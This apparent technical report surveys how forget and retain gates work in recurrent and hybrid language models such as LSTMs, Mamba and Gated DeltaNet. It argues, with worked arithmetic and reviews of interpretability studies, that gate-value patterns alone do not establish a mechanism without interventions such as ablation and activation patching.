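# Learned forget and retain gates in recurrent language models: can their patterns be read as mechanisms?

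## How gates work in recurrent language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Most of the well-known models are Transformers, which store a record of every earlier token and look back over all the records at each step through an operation called attention. A recurrent language model instead carries a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, from one token to the next. A recurrent layer can use only the information about earlier text that this block holds. Gu and Dao (2023, *Mamba*) explain the difference in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the earlier text, so the memory and computation it needs grow with the text's length. A recurrent model does the same amount of computation for every token, but its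 performance is limited by how well the state compresses the earlier text.

At each token, a recurrent language model keeps some share of its old state and adds information about the new token. Learned gates control how much it keeps and how much it adds. A gate is a small part of the network whose output, usually a number between 0 and 1, multiplies another quantity. Researchers who plot these outputs often find regular patterns, and the question for this report is whether such patterns explain how the model works.

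A model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives one vector (a list of numbers) per token from the layer below and passes one up. A channel is one coordinate of a layer's recurrent computation, and a head is a group of channels with its own state. In older models, a layer's state is a vector with one number per channel, while in most newer ones each head's state is a matrix. A single model therefore holds many recurrent states at once, each with its own gates.

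### Why a recurrence needs gates

A single channel without a gate updates its state h by the rule h_t = a·h_(t-1) + x_t, where x_t is the new input and a is a fixed number. After n more tokens, x_t has weight a^n in the state. With a = 0.9, that weight is about 0.00003 after a hundred tokens, so the input has almost no effect. With a = 1.1, it is nearly 14,000, so the old input far outweighs recent ones. When a matrix mixes many channels, the sizes of its eigenvalues control this decay or growth, as a does for one channel.

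During training, the error signal that adjusts the weights travels backwards through the same multiplications, so it shrinks or grows at the same exponential rate. A squashing function can cap the state, but it doesn't stop the error signal from vanishing.

Setting a to exactly 1 avoids both problems but creates another, because the state accumulates every input without clearing any. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) describe this problem in *Gated Delta Networks* for linear attention, a simplified form of attention that runs as a recurrence. Its state can hold only as many cleanly separable items as it has dimensions, so in a longer text the items start to interfere with each other.

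How long a model should keep something depends on the text, so no constant retention rate is right. Gu and Dao showed this with a toy task, Selective Copying, in which the model must reproduce a few marked tokens that lie at random distances among filler. A recurrent layer with constant dynamics reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same layer reached 97.0% once its parameters could vary with the current token.

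### The LSTM and the GRU

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s. Its first version had gates for writing and reading but none for forgetting, so the old state carried over with a factor of 1. Felix Gers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 1999 so that the network could reset itself.

At token t an LSTM layer receives the input x_t and its own previous output h_(t-1). From these it computes a forget gate f_t, an input gate i_t and an output gate o_t, each with one entry per channel. All three have the form σ(W·x_t + U·h_(t-1) + b). W, U and b are learned weights, different for each gate, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer also computes candidate content g_t in the same way, with the function tanh in place of σ, so that its entries lie between −1 and 1. Then it updates its cell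 state c:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

The sign ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. What the layer passes on is a filtered view of the cell:

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Since f and i are separate, a channel has four extreme settings. With f = 1 and i = 0, it keeps its value. With f = 0 and i = 1, it replaces the value. With both at 1, it adds the new input to its old value, as a counter does, and with both at 0, it resets to zero. A channel that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural could keep that value until the verb arrives and then clear it. The output gate o makes f harder to interpret alone, because a channel can keep its content perfectly for fifty tokens while o stays near zero and almost none of that content leaves the channel.

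Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced a leaner design, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, in 2014. It drops the separate cell and the output gate, and it lets one update gate z_t do the work of both f and i:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ ĥ_t

Here ĥ_t is the candidate content, and a separate reset gate scales the old state where it enters the computation of ĥ_t. The weights on the old state and the candidate always sum to 1, so a GRU channel, unlike an LSTM channel, cannot write at full strength without erasing its old state.

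In both designs the gates depend on h_(t-1), so the network cannot compute the gates for token 500 until it has finished token 499. This makes poor use of modern chips, which get their speed from running thousands of operations at once.

### Linear recurrences

Current recurrent models remove this bottleneck. Their gates, as Yang and colleagues explain, look only at the input and not at the previous hidden state, which lets the hardware process all positions of a training text in parallel. The general form is

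new state = retention factor × old state + write

The retention factor is the number that multiplies the old state at one step. The update rule is linear in the old state because it applies no squashing function to that state. We can therefore calculate exactly what share of an old write survives to a later token, as a later section shows.

A gate in a higher layer can respond to context even if it is computed only from its layer's input and not from its layer's state. The input to layer 20, for example, is the output of layer 19, which may already carry a good deal of information about the preceding text.

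#### Mamba

Mamba belongs to the state space models, a family that borrows its equations from control theory. Each channel has a small state of N numbers, which Gu and Dao treat as a process in continuous time, h′(t) = A·h(t) + B·x(t). To run it on tokens, the layer pretends that each token lasts for a certain time Δ, the timestep. The retention factor is then

exp(Δ_t·A)

A consists of one learned negative number for each of the N coordinates, and these numbers are the same for every token. Δ_t is positive and varies because the layer computes it from the current input as softplus(linear function of the input), where softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^u). Gu and Dao call this dependence on the input "selection". They extend it to B, which scales what enters the state, and to C, which scales what leaves it. They left A constant because it acts only through the product Δ·A, and they guessed, without testing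 it in that paper, that a selective A would perform about the same.

A large Δ pushes the retention factor towards 0, so the current input replaces the old state. A small Δ pushes the factor towards 1, so the old state persists and the input barely changes it. With A = −1, a Δ of 3 keeps 5% of the old state and a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99%. Retention depends just as much on A, and with A = −16 the same Δ of 0.01 keeps only 85%. A plot of Δ alone therefore does not show how much the channel retains.

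Gu and Dao also proved that the old gates are a special case of this scheme. Set N = 1, A = −1 and B = 1, and write u for the linear function of the input. The retention factor becomes exp(−ln(1 + e^u)) = 1/(1 + e^u), which is 1 − σ(u). The weight on the new input works out as 1 − exp(−Δ), which is σ(u). With g_t = σ(u), the recurrence reads

h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_(t-1) + g_t·x_t

This is the GRU's update with an input-only gate and a simpler candidate. The theorem covers only the simplified case. In a full Mamba layer, B_t also depends on the token, so a channel with a large Δ can erase its state while writing little to it.

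Gu and Dao expect from these equations that a selective model can skip filler such as "um", drop history that has become irrelevant, and reset at the boundary between two unrelated documents in one training sequence. The equations permit all of this, and evidence that selection helps comes from the toy tasks. In one task, the model must recall which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million, while no other method got beyond twice the training length. This is strong evidence for the architecture, but we can infer little from it about which of the permitted uses a model trained on ordinary text will learn.

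#### Mamba-2

Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the gate in *Transformers are SSMs* and reported a core layer two to eight times faster than Mamba's. In the resulting model, Mamba-2, the retention matrix is the identity matrix times a scalar α_t (*Transformers to SSMs*, 2024), so every number in a head's state shrinks by the same factor. This restriction reduces expressive power, and according to *Drama* (2024), which builds on Mamba-2 for reinforcement learning, the division into several heads is meant to compensate.

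The state of a head is now a matrix S, and it works as a lookup table. For each token the layer computes a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t, all vectors. It stores the value under the key by adding the outer product v_t·k_tᵀ, and it reads by multiplying the state by the query:

S_t = α_t·S_(t-1) + v_t·k_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_t·q_t

A query that resembles an old key retrieves that key's value, scaled by the decay since it was stored. Because α_t scales every entry by the same factor, the head cannot weaken one useless entry without weakening all the others equally. This limitation led Yang and colleagues to their own design.

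#### RWKV

The RWKV models, a separate line of recurrent language models, decay each channel at its own rate. In versions 4 and 5 these rates are constants that training fixes once and for all, so a plot of them over the tokens of a text is a set of flat lines. Version 6 lets them vary with the input. Version 7 goes further, with the update

S_t = S_(t-1)·(diag(d_t) − a_t·b_tᵀ) + v_t·k_tᵀ

The vector d_t holds one retention factor per key coordinate, and each factor scales one column of the state. The term a_t·b_tᵀ removes content along a single chosen direction, in addition to the decay from d_t.

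#### Gated DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet combines Mamba-2's decay with a targeted overwrite that goes back to a learning rule of 1960, the delta rule. When a token arrives with key k_t, the layer first looks up what the state already holds under that key, S_(t-1)·k_t. It then replaces this old value with a blend of old and new, in which the new value has the weight β_t, the write strength. Content under unrelated keys stays where it is. With decay added, the whole update is

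S_t = α_t·S_(t-1)·(I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. With α_t near 0 the head wipes everything. With α_t at 1 only the overwrite remains.

Because the layer scales its keys to length 1, one can read two retention factors off this equation. Content stored under keys at right angles to the current one keeps the share α_t, and content stored under the current key keeps α_t·(1 − β_t). With α_t = 0.99 and β_t = 0.8 those shares are 99% and about 20%. Anyone who plots only α for such a head will see almost no forgetting, even at a token that has just erased most of one entry. (Some variants let β_t go up to 2, in which case the factor along the key can turn negative and flip the sign of what was there.)

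Yang and colleagues offer another interpretation of the same formula, in which the state is a set of weights that the layer trains as it reads. Each token supplies one training example, a key and the value to return for it, and the update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error. On this view, β_t is the learning rate and α_t is weight decay, the shrinking of weights commonly used to reduce overfitting.

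To separate the effects of decay and overwriting, Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens and tested whether they could recall one item hidden in a long text. In 4,000-token texts with repetitive filler, DeltaNet, which overwrites but has no decay, scored 99.0%. Mamba-2, which has decay but doesn't overwrite, scored 65.4%, and Gated DeltaNet, which has both, scored 91.4%. When the filler was real essays, which give the model far more to store by mistake, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that decay hurts plain retention but helps with filtering. The scores fit that account, but they come from comparing whole architectures rather than from tracking α in a trained model, so they don't show which heads do the filtering or at which tokens.

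### Names, and what 1 means

Gate terminology is inconsistent across this literature. An LSTM's "forget gate" keeps all of the old state when its value is 1, and some authors have more sensibly named it the keep gate. In the version of the GRU above, an update gate of 1 erases all of the old state, but published versions differ on which of the two terms is multiplied by z. In Mamba's theorem, g_t = 1 means the state is reset, while a "decay" of 0.99 in Mamba-2 means that 99% of the state is kept. From here on, the retention factor is the share of the old state that survives one step, so 1 keeps everything and 0 erases everything. "Forget gate" and "retain gate" both refer to the part of the network that computes this factor.

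| Model | What the gate depends on | How finely it acts | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | token and previous output | per channel | f_t |
| GRU | token and previous state | per channel | 1 − z_t |
| Mamba | token only | one Δ per channel, N factors from it | exp(Δ_t·A) |
| Mamba-2 | token only | one scalar per head | α_t |
| RWKV-4 and 5 | nothing, fixed after training | per channel | a learned constant |
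| RWKV-6 and 7 | token only | per channel | a vector (d_t in RWKV-7) |
| Gated DeltaNet | token only | one scalar per head, plus the overwrite | α_t, or α_t·(1 − β_t) along the current key |

"Token only" in the table stands for the layer's input at that token, with the caution given earlier.

Many networks also contain gates that don't control forgetting. These gates multiply a layer's output at one position and don't act from one token to the next. Gu and Dao stress this distinction, and their Selective Copying results support it. With these gates around a constant recurrence, accuracy reached only 56 to 57%. It rose above 99% only when the recurrence became selective.

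Retention factors close to 1 are hard to judge by eye, and it helps to convert them into a half-life, the number of tokens after which half of an old write is left. If the factor a is constant, the share left after n tokens is a^n, and setting that to one half gives

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(a)

The half-life is about 6.6 tokens for a = 0.9, 69 for a = 0.99, and 693 for a = 0.999. The last two values of a are nearly indistinguishable on a plot from 0 to 1, although one corresponds to a few sentences and the other to a page or more. In Mamba the half-life is ln(2) / (Δ·|A|), so a steady Δ of 0.01 gives 69 tokens where A = −1 and about four where A = −16. The formula assumes a constant factor, but the factor is rarely constant in a working gate, so for real text a half-life labels a gate value and does not measure memory.

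### Gates in current models

Until a few years ago this was mostly a matter for specialists. Now gated recurrent layers make up most of the stack in some widely used open models. The model card that Qwen, the developer, published for Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 gives 64 layers in 16 identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. That makes 48 recurrent layers out of 64, or three quarters. The earlier Qwen3-Next has the same proportion, with 36 of 48 layers, according to Qwen's card for it. Models of this kind, which mix recurrent layers with attention, are hybrids. (The attention layers carry the name "Gated Attention", but theirs is an output-side gate of the sort just described.)

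Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers because attention can retrieve any earlier token exactly but has to store them all, while a recurrent layer can track a running quantity with little memory but loses detail. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves that the combination helps on one artificial task. The model reads a string of bits and must then combine one requested bit with the parity of the whole string (whether the number of ones is odd or even). With numbers of fixed precision, one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the task without writing out intermediate steps. Attention alone needs intermediate steps, and their number grows with the length of the string. Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state almost as large, in bits, as the string.

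The recurrent layers of such hybrids also appear in interpretability research on other questions. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, copied internal values from one run of Qwen3.6-27B into another to find where the model assembles information it needs for its answer. When the information was the language of a passage, an attention layer did nearly all of the assembling. When the task was to track objects that change places, a later recurrent layer contributed about as much as that attention layer.

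The gates look like the obvious place to start when studying what a recurrent layer does, because there are few of them to read. By the head counts on Qwen's model card, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.8-27B has 48 states, each a 128 by 128 matrix, for a total of 786,432 numbers, but only 48 retention factors. These factors are bounded, so a value of 0.2 or 0.98 has an immediate meaning, unlike a raw activation of the same size. The layer computes them afresh at every token, so a reader can print them above the text and see where they dip. Over a thousand tokens, a gate produces a thousand numbers, compared with about half a million weights for an attention head.

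Such a row doesn't show what the head held. A factor of 0.2 at a full stop means that the head has lost four fifths of its contents, whether or not any later layer uses them.

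## What separates a gate pattern from a mechanism

Suppose a researcher prints the retention factor of a hypothetical head that has only one, as in Mamba-2, over a few hundred pages of text. The factor stays near 0.98 on ordinary tokens and drops to 0.2 at every full stop. Something the head wrote at the start of a twenty-token sentence then keeps about 67% of its strength up to the full stop and about 13% after it. The printout therefore shows that the head clears most of its old content at the end of a sentence. The purpose may well be to keep old sentences from interfering with new ones, but the printout doesn't establish that.

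A gate pattern is a regularity in gate values across layers, channels, heads or kinds of token. For example, a gate's value might be below 0.3 at 95% of full stops and above 0.9 at 95% of other tokens. That describes the pattern completely, and anyone with the model can check it by recording the gate's values. A component's function is what it contributes to the model's output. In this example, the gate's supposed function is to stop the words of one sentence from influencing predictions in the next.

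A mechanism is an account of which parts do what, in what order, to produce a behaviour, and it has to predict what happens when someone changes those parts. For this head, the account might run as follows. The layer below passes up a vector that marks the full stop, and the gate's weights turn that mark into a factor of 0.2. The state shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the head's output over the next few tokens contains little of the old sentence. A later layer reads that output and matches the next verb to the new subject rather than the old one. Any of these steps could be false and the numbers on the printout would be the same. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. The printout gives a candidate for the "where" but very little of the "what".

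At least two other explanations fit the same printout. The gate may respond to full stops because they are common and easy to detect, even though no later layer depends on the drop. Or the head may compensate for another one. If a neighbouring head produces a large output at every full stop and the layer adds the two outputs, the drop would keep the sum from growing too large, which is useful but has nothing to do with separating sentences.

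To tell these accounts apart, the researcher has to interfere with the model, for instance by holding the factor at 0.98 at full stops. If the head resets, the model should then make a particular kind of mistake, such as matching a verb to the subject of the previous sentence. If the drop is idle, predictions should not change. If it compensates, predictions should get worse without any particular kind of mistake standing out, and recover when the researcher also silences the neighbouring head.

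### The argument in six premises

A reader needs six premises to conclude from the printout both that the model learned to clear this head at sentence ends and that this is how it keeps sentences apart.

1. The gate value fixes how long information lasts. This fails if something other than the gate removes the information, as the overwrite in Gated DeltaNet does. It also fails if the information survives elsewhere. Another head may hold the same subject, and in a hybrid model an attention layer can fetch it from before the full stop.
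2. Training produced the pattern. It may have been there from the start. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give each head of their recurrent layer different random gate parameters before training, so some heads forget faster than others before the model has processed any text.
3. The pattern belongs to the function that the network computes, and not to one of several parameter settings that compute the same function. If someone can rescale the weights so that the gates look different while every output stays the same, the look of the gates is partly a matter of units.
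4. Changing the gate changes the behaviour as the account predicts. This fails if nothing changes, and also if the wrong thing changes. A general rise in the model's error shows only that the intervention did damage, which almost any account would predict. (Interventions on Mamba-2's gates at boundary tokens, which a later section describes, bear on this premise.)
5. No other set of units explains the behaviour as well. The usual check is a matched control, a comparison set of similar size, depth or activity that the researcher picks without regard to the supposed function. If ten arbitrary heads from the same layer produce the same effect, the full-stop head has no special claim.
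6. We know what content the head keeps and what it loses. The same drop to 0.2 could remove the number of the subject, the topic of the paragraph or leftover noise.

More modest conclusions need fewer premises. The claim "This head loses most of its contents at full stops" needs only the update rule and the recorded values. Premise 2 is needed only to claim that the model learned this behaviour. A head could drop its contents at full stops because of an accident of initialisation, and later layers could come to rely on this during training. The model would then use the behaviour without having learned to produce it.

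### What each kind of evidence can support

The easiest evidence to collect is descriptive. Researchers record the gate values and count them, in both the trained model and an untrained copy. Together with the update rule, the recorded values show how much of an old write the head retains. The untrained copy shows whether the pattern existed before training.

A probe is a measurement or small classifier that researchers use to find which units carry a given signal. For example, a classifier might recover from the head's state whether the last subject was singular or plural. This would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a signal can be easy to read just because the relevant tokens are in the context. This applies fully to gates. The layer computes the gate from the full stop itself, so a classifier that recovers "full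 stop" from gate values reveals almost nothing.

Ablation means removing a component's activity, or fixing it at some value, to see what changes in the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a test of whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, which it is if the behaviour disappears without it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common versions for attention heads. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average over a dataset, which is less likely to produce values that the rest of the network never receives in normal operation. Zero is a particularly poor choice for a retention factor because it wipes the state instead of removing the gate's influence. To remove the full-stop pattern, one would reset the factor to its usual 0.98.

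If the ablation changes nothing, the head may still do what the account claims. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two parts do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. A second head that also resets at full stops would hide the importance of the first.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test what information the value carries. For example, a researcher can run the model on a sentence with a plural subject, copy the head's state just before the verb, and insert it at the same point in a run with a singular subject. If the model now prefers the plural verb, the state carried the subject's number and later layers used it. Patching can therefore test premise 6, which a probe can't. Researchers can also patch the gate value alone to separate the gate's effect from that of the contents.

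The remaining kind of evidence is whether a pattern predicts behaviour on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets nest correctly. The rules give different answers on a set of 1,000 new strings. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones.

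Then Li and colleagues made all attention uniform. Models with one type of error-tracking head got worse at the nesting rule, as one would expect, but models with the other, much more common type got better at it. Those more common heads were a reliable sign of the rule even though they hindered its execution. Similarly, a full-stop drop could be a good sign that a model treats sentences separately even if the head with the drop doesn't contribute to that separation. Uniform attention had large effects on new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits made up for the loss on familiar data, and they treat a negative ablation result as weak evidence against a mechanism.

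| Evidence | What one would do with the full-stop head | Premises it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Description | record its factors, in the trained model and an untrained copy | 1 (for this head's state) and 2 |
| Probe | read the old subject's number from the state | 6, but only that the content is present |
| Ablation | hold the factor at 0.98 at full stops, here and in control heads | 4, and 5 as far as the controls go |
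| Activation patching | copy the state, or only the gate value, from another text | 4 and 6, and 5 if repeated for other heads |
| Prediction on new inputs | forecast how the model treats text with unusual punctuation | the account of the behaviour, but not the head's part in it |

The table omits premise 3 because measurements on a single network don't settle it. Settling it requires either mathematics or a comparison of several networks that compute the same thing.

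### A useful gate with an unknown job

Researchers also use the word "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they train the model again from the beginning without the part. Mishra and colleagues did this with the forget gate of M²RNN, a recurrent layer that has a matrix state, like the newer models, but applies a squashing function at each step, like the older ones. Its update has the form of the GRU's, with one retention factor f_t per head and a candidate state Z_t:

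H_t = f_t·H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t)·Z_t

They compared four variants with 410 million parameters by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the gate lowered perplexity from 33.45 to 26.95 with a vector state of 1,360 numbers, and from 26.41 to 22.97 (13%) with a matrix state of 86,016 numbers. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gate lowered the matrix version's perplexity from 48.03 to 33.79.

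The gate improves performance, but we don't know how. Mishra and colleagues included it to keep the error signal from vanishing during training. That alone could account for the whole gain, even if no head ever clears itself at a sentence end. The gain could also come from holding names for longer or discarding filler. None of the four variants has a gate frozen at a constant value, so the comparison doesn't show whether it matters that the gate varies from token to token.

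### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had much the same argument about attention in 2019. Many text classifiers of the time were bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on top. This layer gave each position a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the model predicted from the weighted average of the LSTM's hidden states. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as the reason for the prediction.

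Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first claim, they ranked words by weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, averaged about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

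The second test kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. Both often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was hospital records that indicated diabetes, where shuffling the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telling words decide such cases.

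Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the trained module that computes them, and had done so separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly many weightings give the same answer. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and they proposed four tests of their own.

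They froze the weights at a uniform value. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, barely moved on one news dataset (0.964 to 0.960) but fell on the diabetes records (0.775 to 0.706). Where a model doesn't need attention, they argued, there is no point in interpreting it. They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. They also trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different weights. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Finally, they handed the weights to a simple model that processes one word at a time. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model, which suggests that the original weights contain real information about which words matter.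 (On records of anaemia patients the adversarial weights did just as well as the originals.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the adversarial results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its prediction. They thought attention could still offer a plausible account, and that the dispute depended on whether people used "explanation" to mean a faithful account or a plausible one. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) later found that adversarial weights were harder to produce in a modified model, and in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) the trained adversary failed on question answering and inference tasks.

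Most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests carry over to gates with little change. One can freeze a gate at its average and check whether the model gets worse, retrain from several starting points and see whether the full-stop head reappears, or try to train a model with the same outputs but different gates. Success in the last test would weaken the case for premise 3. Their objection to detached weights also applies, since a gate value set by hand may be one that the trained gate would never produce.

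Jain and Wallace's shuffle is a worse fit. Retention factors multiply along the text, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. In a head with plain decay, shuffling the factors within a passage therefore doesn't change how much of the earlier content remains at the end of the passage. It changes only how much remains of what the head wrote during the passage, so a prediction that relied entirely on the older content could stay the same. Keeping everything else fixed is also harder, because changing a factor alters the state at every later token, which alters the inputs to the layers above and therefore their gates.

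Gates have one advantage over attention weights. An attention weight scales a single reading of a hidden state, and the hidden state is still there for the next reading. A retention factor multiplies the state directly, so what the head loses at one token is missing at every later one unless the layer writes it again. For the head's own state, premise 1 therefore follows from arithmetic. Premise 6 doesn't, because a recurrent state mixes information from across the text. Jain and Wallace suspected that this kind of mixing in LSTM hidden states explained their low correlations, since it means that a weight on a position isn't a weight on a word.

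### Causal abstraction and rival explanations

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats every statement about a "mechanism" or "circuit" as a causal claim and asks for an estimand, the precise quantity that the method targets. "The head matters for sentence boundaries" doesn't specify an estimand. One that would fit is the change in the probability of the correct verb form after a full stop when the factor is 0.98 instead of 0.2. *Position* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, which are what must be true for the evidence to single out their explanation.

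The most developed standard is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same change to a variable and its assigned part. The algorithm describes the network correctly to the extent that the two then give the same output. The change is usually an interchange intervention, which replaces a value with the one it has on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the outputs match, with 1 meaning that they always do.

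The algorithm for the full-stop head could have one variable, the grammatical number of the current subject, which a full stop resets to blank. Swapping the head's state between a text with a singular subject and one with a plural subject should then change the verb if done mid-sentence, but have no effect if done right after the full stop. This tests the reset without changing the gate. The test is demanding because a factor of 0.2 leaves a fifth of the old content in place, so the account holds only if later layers don't use that remainder.

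Several different explanations can fit a network's behaviour perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three units each, they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found many sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single sub-network. Both algorithms they tried on the XOR network reached an accuracy of 1, and each could be matched to more than one place in the network. In their view, the field can either give up on finding a unique explanation and ask only for prediction and control, or adopt stricter criteria.

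Gated recurrent networks can also solve the same task with different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 of them to report the parity of a string of bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then ran interchange interventions, which replace the values of hidden units with their values from a run on another string. They tested every possible set of units to find the smallest one whose replacement made the network answer according to the other string more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In ten networks, this number changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

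They also prove a limit on what such experiments can establish. A finite experiment can certify a claim only if its results would differ statistically between the actual network and the closest network for which the claim is false. Smaller differences take more interventions to detect. The evidence needed also depends on the form of the claim. For example, finding one set of at most three units that carries the parity is enough to show that such a set exists.

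Premise 5 is harder to establish because it requires that no other set of heads does as well. Each recurrent layer in Qwen3.8-27B has 48 heads, so this means ruling out 1,128 pairs and 17,296 triples in a single layer.

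## Gate patterns reported across layers, channels, heads and tokens

A model with 12 layers of 12 gated heads produces 144,000 retention factors for a text of a thousand tokens. Published gate plots are therefore nearly always summaries, and an apparent pattern in the model can depend on what the summary leaves out.

### Saturation counts and coloured text

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small LSTMs and GRUs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They plotted each gate in a three-layer model as a circle whose coordinates were the share of characters at which it was left-saturated and the share at which it was right-saturated.

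Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates in the LSTM were right-saturated almost all the time, and described the corresponding cells as nearly perfect integrators that remember values for very long periods. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time. Gates in the second and third layers were usually close to one extreme or the other, while first-layer gates were in between much more often. Karpathy and colleagues found this difference in all their models but could not explain it. In the GRU's first layer, reset gates almost never rose above 0.9 and update gates rarely fell below 0.1, which suggested that the layer made little use of its previous state.

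The threshold of 0.9 is too low to support the phrase "very long periods". A forget gate fixed at 0.91 would count as right-saturated at every character, yet the cell would lose half of a stored value in about seven characters and more than 99% of it in fifty. The count also ignores order, so a gate that stays near 1 for 900 characters and near 0 for the next 100 gets the same score as one that drops to 0 at every tenth character, although only the first can carry information from one sentence to the next.

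The best-known pictures in the study by Karpathy and colleagues instead show passages of text with each character coloured by the value of a single cell. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Another started high on each line and declined with every character until the line break, so it tracked position in the line. In the Linux code, some cells were active inside comments or strings, and one rose with the depth of nesting. Many other cells showed no pattern that a reader could name.

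These pictures show the cell state, not the gates. The quotation cell stayed on through quotations of about 230 characters, even though training passed the error signal back only 100 characters. If the cell wrote its value once and then kept it, the forget gate would have to average about 0.997 for half the value to remain at the end. The cell could also use a much lower forget gate and rewrite the value at every character, and the coloured text would look the same.

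Karpathy and colleagues didn't change any gate or cell in a trained model, so the study is descriptive. The term "quote detection cell" is safe to use if it means that the cell's value follows the quotation marks. The study didn't test whether the model relies on that cell to close a quotation.

### Histograms by layer

*GatedFWA* (Liu, Bai and Bouganis, 2025) plots a histogram for each layer of a language model with gated attention, which shows the whole spread of values rather than only the two ends of the range that a saturation count covers. The model is a Transformer in which each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, 512 in the main language-modelling runs. For each token and head, the layer computes a non-negative number α_t from its input and uses exp(−α_t) as the retention factor. The layer multiplies the attention weight on an earlier token by the product of all the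 factors since that token, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

The factors in layer 1 are spread widely, with many in the low and middle part of the range. They move towards 1 with depth, and in the higher layers most form a sharp peak just below it. Liu and colleagues found the same trend in layers 1 to 6 of the basic model and layers 1 to 12 of an extended version, which can also reach text outside the window through summaries of older blocks and a few selected blocks. They describe it as a hierarchy in which "early layers filter and later layers retain".

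The histograms are not enough to show either filtering or switching. Filtering means dropping some things and keeping others, but a histogram pools all tokens, so we can't tell whether layer 1 drops filler or drops everything at the same rate. It also pools heads, so two humps could come from heads that switch between two values or from two groups of heads that never switch.

The label "retain" has a different problem. A factor of 1 at every token would turn the layer into ordinary sliding-window attention, so a peak near 1 would also appear if the higher layers had little use for the gate. Factors near 1 can also retain very different amounts. At a constant 0.99, only 0.6% of a token's original weight is left at the far end of a 512-token window, compared with 60% at 0.999, and both values could easily fall in the same bar of the histogram.

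Liu and colleagues describe the trained gates without intervening on them, but they also trained matching models with and without the gate. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the gate lowered validation loss from 3.274 to 3.255 in models of about 125 million parameters and from 2.887 to 2.871 in models of about 360 million. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't show which layers produced it. One could test this by fixing the factor at 1 in the higher layers of the trained model. If the loss stayed the same, the gates in those layers would not be contributing to the gain.

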